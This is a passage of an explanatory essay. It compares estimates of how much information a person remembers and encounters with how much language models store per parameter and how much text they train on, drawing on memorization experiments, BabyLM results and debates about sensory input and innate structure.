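| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Word forms | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 553,809 to 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Syntax | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | 12.5 million | 0.8 to 41 million |

The total comes to 1.56 megabytes, or about 1,900 bits a day from birth to age 18.

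**Speech sounds.** Hearing the difference between "p" and "b" depends partly on how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate. A newborn might treat any delay within the range of hearing as equally likely, while an adult expects a narrow range for each sound. Mollica and Piantadosi calculated that learning the narrow range for a cue like this takes 3 to 5 bits. They allowed 15 bits for each of 50 sounds.

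**Word forms.** They assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms. If each sound in a word were independent of the others, an average word would take 43 bits to specify, which is within Landauer's range. But sounds follow patterns, and the figure falls to 16 bits with a model that uses the three preceding sounds. It was still falling as they added context, so they guessed 10 bits.

Word meanings make up 96% of the total and are the hardest part to measure, because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning is. Mollica and Piantadosi represented meanings as regions in a many-dimensional space, where similar words lie close together. Learning the word "accordion" narrows its possible meaning from the whole space to a small region, even if the learner still isn't sure whether a concertina counts. The information gained depends on how much smaller the region is than the space.

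They estimated the two sizes from distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. This gave 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension, and they settled on one bit. They used 300 dimensions, a figure from a 1997 paper that Landauer co-wrote on a statistical model of word meaning. Multiplying 40,000 words by 300 dimensions by one bit gives 12 million bits.

This calculation seems to contain a small mistake. If learning a word shrinks the spread of possible meanings from *R* to *r* in each dimension, the gain for a normal distribution is log₂(*R*/*r*) bits per dimension. Mollica and Piantadosi use half of that, because their formula for many dimensions leaves out a square that is in their formula for one dimension. Correcting it would double the estimate for meanings to 24 million bits, still below their upper bound.

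The lower bound is based instead on a hypothetical child who is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with each. There are 40,000 factorial possible pairings, so picking out the right one takes about 554,000 bits, or 14 bits per word.

**Word frequencies.** In an online experiment, 251 people judged which of two words was more common and were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi took this to mean that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. But they counted every pair from the same level as an error, even though people would get half of those pairs right by guessing. Correcting this gives about two levels, or one bit per word. The change hardly affects the total, since word frequencies account for less than 1% of it.

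**Syntax.** A speaker knows how the words of a sentence group together. Three words can group in two ways, so knowing the right one takes one bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so knowing the right one takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences that linguists chose to cover the main structures of English. The total, 697 bits, is small given how much linguists have argued over whether children could learn syntax at all. It covers only the groupings and leaves out a speaker's knowledge of which group is the subject and which is the object.

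Knowing English would therefore take up only about 1% of Landauer's billion bits, leaving the rest for faces, places, facts and personal history. Landauer's 2002 estimate for word knowledge is over 30 times larger than Mollica and Piantadosi's total, at about 10,000 bits per word if a person knows 40,000 words. Westbury remembers the figure but not the method, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

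Mollica and Piantadosi also left out several kinds of linguistic knowledge they had no good way to quantify, such as intonation, conversational conventions and which words are likely to follow which. The last is a large omission for a comparison with language models, because those models essentially learn to predict the next word.

### Counting synapses

The other way to estimate memory is to count the places where the brain could store it. Neurons signal to each other across junctions called synapses, and learning makes some synapses stronger and others weaker. Merkle cites estimates of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses in a human brain. Multiplying by a few bits per synapse gives the brain's raw storage capacity.

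The number of bits a synapse can store depends on how precisely the brain can set its strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision by comparing the pairs of synapses that one neuron occasionally forms on the same branch of another. Both synapses in a pair have experienced the same signals, so they ought to have the same strength, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets it.

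Bartol and colleagues used electron microscope images to reconstruct a six-micrometre-wide block of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. They measured the spines, small bumps on the receiving neuron whose size correlates closely with the strength of the synapse. The block contained ten suitable pairs of spines, and earlier images from two other rats provided seven more.

The largest spines had 60 times the volume of the smallest, but volumes within a pair typically differed by only about 8%. Synapses from one neuron onto different branches had experienced different signals, and their volumes varied by 39%. The 60-fold range has room for about 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time. Since log₂ 26 is 4.7, each synapse could store 4.7 bits. Requiring the observer to be right 76% of the time lowers this to 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

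Seventeen pairs from one region of the rat brain is a small sample for estimating the capacity of the whole human brain. The calculation also assumes that all 26 sizes are equally common, but most of the spines were small, and an uneven distribution has lower entropy. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses a different method and finds 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals, including 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus.

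The number of synapses is a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of bits each one stores. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses per neuron and 4.7 bits per synapse to get 2.8 × 10^15 bits. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts with 10^15 synapses and a raw capacity of 5 to 10 bits each, then divides by ten to allow for redundancy, which leaves about 10^15 bits.

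*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* also credits Landauer with an estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 bits and presents it as roughly matching the synapse count. His actual estimate was at least ten thousand times smaller.

Some discussions cite an even larger number, John von Neumann's estimate from the 1950s that a brain conducts about 10^20 bits' worth of nerve impulses in a lifetime. This counts the signals that pass through the brain, many of them carried by the same synapses, and not how much the brain stores.

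### Why is the brain's capacity so much larger?

A capacity of 10^15 bits would be a million times the amount that Landauer's methods detect, and 10^13 bits would be ten thousand times that amount.

Part of the explanation is that synapses do much more than hold testable memories, since large areas of the brain handle perception and movement. But Lesk reports that Landauer observed the brain would still be an inefficient store if only 1% of it were for memory. With a total capacity of 10^15 bits, that 1% would hold 10^13, ten thousand times what people seem to remember.

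Retrieval probably accounts for much of the rest. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting the possible states of a synapse gives only an upper bound on memory capacity. An observer who could inspect every synapse directly would reach that bound, but a brain has to recover its memories through the firing of neurons, and many memories share the same synapses.

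Continual learning makes this worse, because new memories disturb old ones. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses a model in which each synapse has just two strengths. In a large network of this kind, the information stored grows only with the square root of the number of synapses, so a hundred times as many synapses hold ten times as much. Such a network stores the most when each new memory changes only a small fraction of the synapses. A brain could avoid some of this loss by dividing its synapses among many separate networks, so the square-root rule can't simply be applied to the whole brain.

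Landauer thought the brain stores information this inefficiently because doing so makes the information easier to use. A compressed file takes up little space but is awkward to search, and people need to find a relevant fact from a vague cue within a second or so. Some of the gap may also exist because Landauer's tests missed a great deal of unconscious knowledge. Nobody has worked out how much each explanation contributes.

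The synapse count is relevant to someone who wants to copy a brain's wiring or know how much hardware evolution needed to produce a human mind. Landauer's figure is relevant to a question he raised: "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?"

### The ratio of a training corpus to a person's memory

The largest disclosed training corpora contain 10^14 compressed bits, 100,000 times Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for what a person remembers. The table shows how this ratio changes with other estimates of human memory.

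| Figure for one person | Bits | Ratio of a 10^14-bit corpus to it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10^7 | 8,000,000 |
| Landauer's lowest estimate | 5 × 10^8 | 200,000 |
| Landauer's rounded figure | 10^9 | 100,000 |
| Landauer's highest estimate | 3.4 × 10^9 | 30,000 |
| Synapse count, low | 10^13 | 10 |
| Synapse count, high | 2.8 × 10^15 | 0.04 |

One brain could hold 28 copies of the largest corpus, based on the highest synapse count, although that corpus is tens or hundreds of thousands of times larger than what a person remembers, according to Landauer's estimates. Measuring the corpus in stored bits instead of compressed bits would multiply every ratio by ten, but compressed bits match Landauer's method better.

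The ratio of 100,000 compares the amount of data a model trains on with the amount a person remembers, so it doesn't mean that a model knows 100,000 times as much as a person.

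## How much of its training corpus does a model retain?

After training, a language model no longer has access to its corpus. It keeps only what is stored in its parameters, so their contents are a better match for a person's memory than the corpus is. Experiments on small models suggest that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. If that rate also holds for models thousands of times larger, one with 1.6 trillion parameters could store 3 to 6 trillion bits. That is a few per cent of a 10^14-bit corpus and several thousand times Landauer's estimate for a person.

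### Memorizing random strings

A model that correctly completes a sentence from its corpus might have memorized the sentence, or might just predict English well. Landauer faced the same problem when testing people, so he compared those who had read a text with those who had not. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided the problem by training models on unpredictable text.

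The strings were 64 tokens long, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits of information, and each string contains 704. The strings have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The amount memorized is the strings' total information minus the model's total loss on them, measured in bits. If the loss on one string is 204 bits, the model has memorized 500 of its 704 bits.

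The models were small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They memorized small sets of strings completely, but with larger sets the total amount memorized levelled off. One model with 1.06 million parameters memorized at most 3.75 million bits, enough for about 5,300 whole strings. The maximum grew in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

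These models used 16 bits for each parameter. Using 32 bits raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space did not store data. These figures are lower bounds, because models might store more with a better training method.

Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on ordinary text, but this tested their capacity estimate only indirectly. They used the estimate to predict how well an outsider could tell, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training data. For the largest model, they chose three dataset sizes that they predicted would give scores of 55, 75 and 95, where guessing would score 50. The actual scores were 54.6, 71.1 and 95.9.

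### What happens when the data exceeds the capacity?

Real text has patterns that a model can learn, so Morris and colleagues isolated the detail specific to the training passages by subtracting whatever a reference model trained on far more text could already predict. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount of this detail in the model rose until the model reached its capacity, and then fell. The model's predictions of new text got worse as the dataset's size approached that capacity and improved rapidly beyond it. One possible explanation is that a model without room for each passage has to store what the passages have in common.

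The passages a full model still memorizes tend to be unusual. In a 20-million-parameter model trained on about 65,000 passages of mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages contained other languages. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token. Models trained on large datasets without duplicates completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so they retain little of an ordinary passage's exact wording.

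In other experiments, models generalized first, which casts doubt on the idea that they memorize until they run out of room and only then generalize. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) describes models trained on an artificial language with 60 words in six categories. Knowing the language's grammar perfectly saves 14.5 bits per sentence compared with guessing, and any further saving requires memory of particular sentences. Early in training, the savings on training sentences and new sentences rose together towards 14.5 bits. The larger models memorized particular sentences only later, and their predictions of new ones then got worse.

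Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that some small models learned a general rule for an arithmetic task straight away, even though they had room to memorize all the answers. This challenges the idea that models generalize only after they run out of room to memorize, but a model's total storage can still be limited whether it memorizes or generalizes first.

### Counting facts

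Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier measured how many facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one randomly chosen attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
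| Total | | 47.59 |

Each person's name adds a few more bits. A program turned the attributes into short biographies, wording the same facts in different ways. Allen-Zhu and Li then counted the loss only on the tokens that stated a fact. If a model gives the right university a probability of one half, it is missing one bit, so it has learned 7.23 of the 8.23 bits.

The tested models had 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Two newer designs, LLaMA and Mistral, stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2.

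After some training on questions about half of the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half. When each person's biography always had the same wording, however, models stored nearly as many bits but could answer almost no questions. A test of what a model can retrieve may therefore miss much of what it stores, as with a person's memory.

### Repetition, precision and sparse models

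When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues saw a similar effect with random strings. On their largest dataset, of 8 million strings, a model made only about 256 passes and stored about 55% as much as it did on smaller datasets.

Irrelevant text reduces how much a model retains. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of a corpus with biographies of people who each appeared less than once on average. Models stored about one-twentieth as much about the people who appeared 100 times as they did without the irrelevant biographies. Starting every useful biography with a special marker reduced the loss to a factor of two. Many facts in a real corpus are also rare, and a website's name could serve as the marker there.

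Developers often round a model's parameters after training to save memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on the facts stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that training with low precision in mind might avoid this loss.

*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested that idea on models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters. At 4-bit precision, the smallest model kept 89% of its 16-bit capacity, but the largest kept only 32%. At the lowest precision, where most parameters could take only three values, the larger models learned many facts and then lost most of them late in training. A different training schedule raised the final capacity of the largest of these models by a factor of 4.3, so some of the loss came from unstable training rather than a lack of room.

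Allen-Zhu and Li built a mixture-of-experts model that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Its storage capacity was 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times lower when each fact appeared 100 times. If capacity depended on the parameters used for each token, it would have been about eleven times lower.

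Later work on larger models also suggests that total parameters matter more for storage. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues found in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) that performance on memorization tasks improved with total parameters. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), two mixture-of-experts models could still define rare words after severe rounding, while small ordinary models with similar computation per token often could not.

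Extra computation doesn't add storage either. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested models that pass each token through the same layers four times. These models were better at combining facts but still stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as models that used their layers once.

### Why do the two figures differ?

Morris and colleagues found that models store 3.6 bits per parameter, while Allen-Zhu and Li found 2, partly because they counted different things. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and counted every token. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies and counted only the facts, though the models also had to learn the sentences around them. In most of the random-string datasets, each string also appeared in training far more often than each biographical fact did. With 16,000 strings, for example, each string appeared about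 128,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each fact.

These differences may not explain the whole gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on bare facts instead of sentences. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", but with the names paired at random, and the models saw each one up to 40,000 times. The smallest models that got every fact right still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets. Requiring every answer to be right may have lowered the figure, since Morris and colleagues also gave credit for partial memory.

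Basareh and colleagues put more emphasis on another result, that the number of facts a network can learn grows exponentially with its width. This result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of parameters for each name, and so it only seems to contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, worth about 700,000 bits. The network that learned it had about 316,000 parameters in the table and only 4,617 outside it, which gives 2.2 bits per parameter overall.

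Song and Ye adapted the random-data method to another family of small models and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. The rate therefore depends on the design, the training and the task, so the figure of 3.6 doesn't apply to every model. The figure of 2 bits is probably better for comparison with Landauer's estimate, because it is based on facts that a model can use to answer questions, and Landauer tested people's memory in much the same way.

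### A model with 1.6 trillion parameters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its 33 trillion training tokens come to about 10^14 compressed bits. This table applies the rates from the small experiments to it:

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Share of corpus | Multiple of Landauer's 10^9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 5.8 × 10^12 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
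| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 3.2% | 3,200 |
| The same, in a mixture-of-experts model | 1.5 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 2.5% | 2,500 |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| Rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1% | 1,100 |

The top row is optimistic for this model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, its expert parameters, which are used for only some tokens, take up 4 bits each, so storing 3.6 bits of data in each would leave almost no unused space. The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because DeepSeek trained the model to work at 4-bit precision instead of just rounding its parameters afterwards.

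The model's parameters have to hold grammar, programming languages and other general patterns as well as specific text, so a share of 3% does not mean that the model can recite 3% of its corpus. A general pattern may take up few bits and still make billions of tokens easier to predict, so a model can predict text well while retaining very little of any one document. Spread evenly over the corpus, 3.2 to 5.8 trillion bits is only 0.1 to 0.17 bits per token.

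The share of its training text that a model retains depends mostly on how much text it trains on for its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 21 tokens per parameter. At about 3 bits per token after compression, that is 62 bits of text for each parameter, which can hold perhaps 2 to 4 bits. The smallest Qwen3 model trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. At the same 3 bits per token, it could retain only one part in 50,000 of its training text, even if each parameter held 3.6 bits.

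All these totals for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are extrapolated from much smaller models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 80,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the random-string experiments and 3,200 times as many as the largest in the biography experiments. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its design is much more complicated than that of the small mixture-of-experts models Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

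Some evidence suggests that storage keeps growing at this scale. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on factual questions, many of them obscure. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did. Models released in 2026 scored no better than models of the same size from 2023, which suggests that newer training methods have not greatly increased the number of facts stored per parameter. These scores don't convert directly into bits, so they can't confirm the 2-bit rate.

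The comparison with people is also biased because Landauer estimated what people had actually retained, while most rates in the table are maximums for models that saw the same material hundreds or thousands of times. A real corpus repeats some facts often and others hardly at all, so a model may hold fewer usable facts than the table indicates.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need 500 million parameters to hold the billion bits that Landauer estimated a person remembers. This comparison requires much less extrapolation, because Allen-Zhu and Li tested models of about that size. If both estimates are right, a one-gigabyte model with 16-bit parameters can store as much information as one person remembers.

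## Why do models need so much more text than people?

By college age, a person has heard and read about 350 million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, which is 75,000 times as many. A model with 500 million parameters could hold as much as Landauer estimated that a person remembers, so lack of storage doesn't explain the difference.

The usual explanations are that people also learn through their senses, that evolution gives them a head start, that they choose what to learn and have others to teach them, or that brains have a better way of learning. Nobody has shown that any of these accounts for the whole gap. Experiments on small models suggest that a better training method can match the results of training on more than ten times as much text, which is still far less than the 75,000-fold gap.

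### How many words does a person encounter?

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) cites a 2012 paper by Levy and colleagues for the figure of 350 million words, the average number a college-aged person has encountered. Over 20 years, that is 48,000 words a day, or a little over five hours of speech at 150 words a minute. This is plausible for someone who also reads and watches television, but seems high for a small child.

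Estimates for children are lower. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites a range of 2 to 7 million words a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million words by age five. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) puts it at no more than 100 million by age 12.

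| Estimate of a person's exposure | Words | How many times larger a 33-trillion-token corpus is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 million a year, continued to age 20 | 40 to 140 million | 190,000 to 660,000 |
| By age 5 | 50 million | 530,000 |
| By age 12 | At most 100 million | At least 260,000 |
| By college age | 350 million | 75,000 |

Getting through DeepSeek's corpus at the college student's pace would take 1.5 million years. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT.

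At 3 bits per token, the 350 million words a person encounters compress to about 1.3 × 10^9 bits. This happens to be close to Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers, so dividing the size of a model's training corpus by a person's exposure to language gives nearly the same ratio as dividing it by a person's memory.

The ratio overstates how much more text a model needs to learn the same things, because much of the extra text teaches it things that most people never learn. In Oh and Linzen's example, a large model predicts "Tupelo" in a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born, but many readers never knew this or have forgotten it. Large models now predict the next word much better than people do. Up to about 2022, models that predicted text better were also better at predicting which words slow human readers down. Since then the relationship has reversed, and models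 trained on less text match human readers more closely.

### What can a model learn from a child's share of text?

A more direct way to measure the gap is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it can do. BabyLM, an annual research competition that began in 2023, does this. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, limit one English track to 100 million words and the other to 10 million. The standard 100-million-word corpus has about 29 million words of conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. The rest is mostly adult dialogue and Wikipedia articles in simple English. Entrants can also assemble their own corpora.

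Since 2025 the organisers have also limited training to ten passes through the corpus. Even so, a model in the larger track can process a billion words, nearly three times as many as a college student has encountered. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence only once.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover basic knowledge of the world, the properties of invented concepts, everyday physical reasoning and keeping track of objects as they move between boxes. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report these scores for models trained on 100 million words:

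| Test | Score from guessing (%) | GPT-2 baseline (%) | Their best model overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Properties of concepts (COMPS) | 50 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| Tracking objects | 20 | 16.9 | 20.9 |
| Physical reasoning (GlobalPIQA) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |

Their model ranked 6th of 55 in September 2026 and had the highest world-knowledge score in the track. So a model can learn a good deal of grammar from as much text as a child gets, but it does no better than guessing on the last two tests.

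The best BLiMP scores Bazin and colleagues found for models of this kind were 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, achieved both model scores. A third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so GPT-BERT indirectly benefited from far more than 100 million words.

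Models do worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. The simpler rule of moving the first "is" works for most short sentences, but here it gives "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" Children learn the right rule, but Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on child-sized corpora tend to follow the simpler one. They also report that GPT-2 models score barely above chance on question formation whether they train on 10 million words or 50 million.

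*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes two further weaknesses of models trained on 100 million words. They fall well short of children at judging whether a reply is suitable, especially whether it gives the right amount of information. They also can't reliably pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Earlier research found that the internal mechanism for this appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 6 to 11 times as many words as a college student has encountered.

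### How much difference does the training method make?

The same competition gives a rough measure of how much text a better method can save. GPT-2 learns only by predicting the next token. GPT-BERT also learns to fill in blanked-out tokens, using the words on both sides. The organisers trained both for ten passes on the standard corpora as baselines for the 2025 round. These are the average scores on the language tasks, using the best GPT-BERT variant for each corpus:

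| Method | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |

GPT-BERT learned more from 10 million words than GPT-2 did from 100 million, with about a third as many parameters. On these tests, the better method therefore more than made up for having a tenth of the text. Some of the advantage probably came from tuning, since the organisers describe the GPT-2 baseline as naively trained.

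Progress since then has been slower. In the 100-million-word track in 2025, the winner on language tasks scored 58.4, which did not beat the previous year's method. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline.

By September 2026, the leading entry in the 10-million-word track came from an AI system that devised and ran its own experiments. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entry scored 42.25 on the 2026 overall average, 0.45 points ahead of the best entry from another team. That average includes different tests from the 2025 one, so the two years' scores aren't comparable.

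### Do the senses make up the difference?

One reply to the whole comparison is that it leaves out most of what people learn from. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known version of this argument in early 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

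$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

LeCun compared this with a language model trained on 10^13 tokens at 2 bytes each, and concluded that the child had taken in about 50 times as much data. The rate per fibre is uncertain. In later talks LeCun used 1 byte per second, which lowers the child's total to 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, about the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus stored as text.

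Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, arrived at a much smaller number in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) by estimating how much information people use when they act. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, which is 10 bits per second at Shannon's one bit per character. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and the champion's rate is 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for many other activities.

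The choice between the two rates reverses the comparison. By age four, a child has been awake for about 58 million seconds:

| Measure | Bits per second | Bits by age four | Compared with a 10^14-bit corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, 10 bytes per fibre per second | 160 million | 9.2 × 10^15 | The child has 92 times as much |
| Optic nerves, 1 byte per fibre per second | 16 million | 9.2 × 10^14 | The child has 9 times as much |
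| Human behaviour | 10 | 5.8 × 10^8 | The model has 170,000 times as much |

Neither rate measures how much information a child can learn from. The optic-nerve figures are closer to a capacity, which is the same even when a person is looking at a blank wall. The figure of 10 bits per second measures the information people act on in the moment, but they may also learn from information they never act on. Landauer's estimate that people retain about two bits per second is much closer to the lower figure, though it also doesn't cover some kinds of learning.

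Gwern Branwen objects in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that sensory input is extremely repetitive. Successive glimpses of a room are nearly the same, and image models can represent a picture with a few hundred or a thousand tokens. If a child saw a completely new picture every waking second, and each took 1,000 tokens to represent, the total would be 58 billion tokens by age four, about one-570th of DeepSeek's corpus. The comparison is loose because image and text tokens can hold different amounts of information, but it shows how much of the optic-nerve total could be repetition.

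LeCun answers that repetition helps learning because it lets a learner predict one part of a scene from another. A child who watches thousands of objects fall can learn something about gravity, even though the thousandth fall adds little new information. This is a good reason to expect vision to teach physics, but a weaker reason to expect it to replace trillions of words of text.

Branwen's second objection is that people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a person's senses take in 159 petabytes of raw data over 30 years, 153 of them through sight. By that count, someone born blind misses 96% of the data. Blindness would severely impair reasoning if the amount of raw data mattered as much as the optic-nerve argument implies.

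However, the remaining 4% is about 4 × 10^16 bits, more than any disclosed corpus contains, even when measured as stored text. The objection shows that human intelligence depends very little on the number of sensory bits, but because so much input remains, it doesn't show that people could learn without senses.

Branwen's further claim that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks is too broad. Blind children generally become fluent speakers. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn sign language at about the age when hearing children learn to talk, while those who get neither speech nor sign early on often have lasting difficulty. Access to language seems to matter more for learning it than sensory bandwidth does.

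Adding pictures to small training corpora hasn't helped much so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. The only such entry in 2025 did worse than the baselines. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the preprocessed images they supplied were part of the problem.

Scientific American reports that a model at New York University learned some words from 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, paired with transcripts of what the child heard. Those 61 hours are less than 0.4% of a four-year-old's waking life. The experiment shows that a model can learn to connect words with objects from very little data, but naming objects is a small part of knowing a language.

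### Does evolution give people a head start?

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that people "start out intelligent at simple things", while today's AI can start out very dumb. Brasoveanu and colleagues cite an experiment in which babies just seven months old learned a pattern of syllables such as ABA and recognized it in syllables they had not heard before. Babies that age have heard only about 1 to 4 million words, at a rate of 2 to 7 million a year.

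One could think of evolution as a very long training run before a child is born, though the child inherits the results mainly through the genome. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, or two bits, so it holds at most 6.2 × 10^9 bits. That is about 1/16,000 the size of a 10^14-bit corpus, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. It is also far too small to set the strength of 10^14 synapses one by one.

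This limit means people can't inherit anything like a training corpus, but they might not need to. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for English syntax was only about 700 bits, which would fit in the genome millions of times over. Vocabulary has to come from experience, since it differs between languages. A general learning procedure could also be very compact, just as the software that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model it produces.

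The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children must inherit constraints on grammar, because the sentences they hear are consistent with many grammars, yet all children settle on the right one. Some researchers think language models have refuted this by learning grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models that learn grammar well do so from far more text than any child hears. They add that the failure of small models to learn grammar well doesn't prove Chomsky right either, since a different model without built-in grammar might succeed.

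Branwen doubts that evolution found a vastly better design for the human brain in particular. Humans are genetically close to other primates, and human brains look much like larger versions of other primate brains. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but none has clearly beaten backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to adjust a model's parameters. This is evidence against brains having a single trick that models lack, though brains may use rules that researchers haven't tried.

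### Do children choose better lessons?

Children can ask questions and experiment, while a language model takes whatever text its developers supply. Being able to choose questions can, in principle, enormously reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a million items are arranged so that all those of one kind come before all those of another, and a learner has to find where the kind changes. By asking about the middle item, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on, the learner can find it in 20 questions. With randomly chosen examples, it would take something like a million.

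Branwen accepts that this could in theory account for the entire gap, but points out that children don't seem to choose very efficiently. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore new games largely at random. This objection is only partly convincing, because a child could learn something new from the hundredth viewing. Still, their behavior is hard to reconcile with a strategy that needs only 20 questions where others need a million.

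In the BabyLM competition, sorting text from easy to hard has not consistently helped. Charpentier and colleagues report substantially better results from methods that select text by how poorly the model predicts it or how much it changes the model. These methods still choose from a fixed collection, while a child can get new answers by asking questions.

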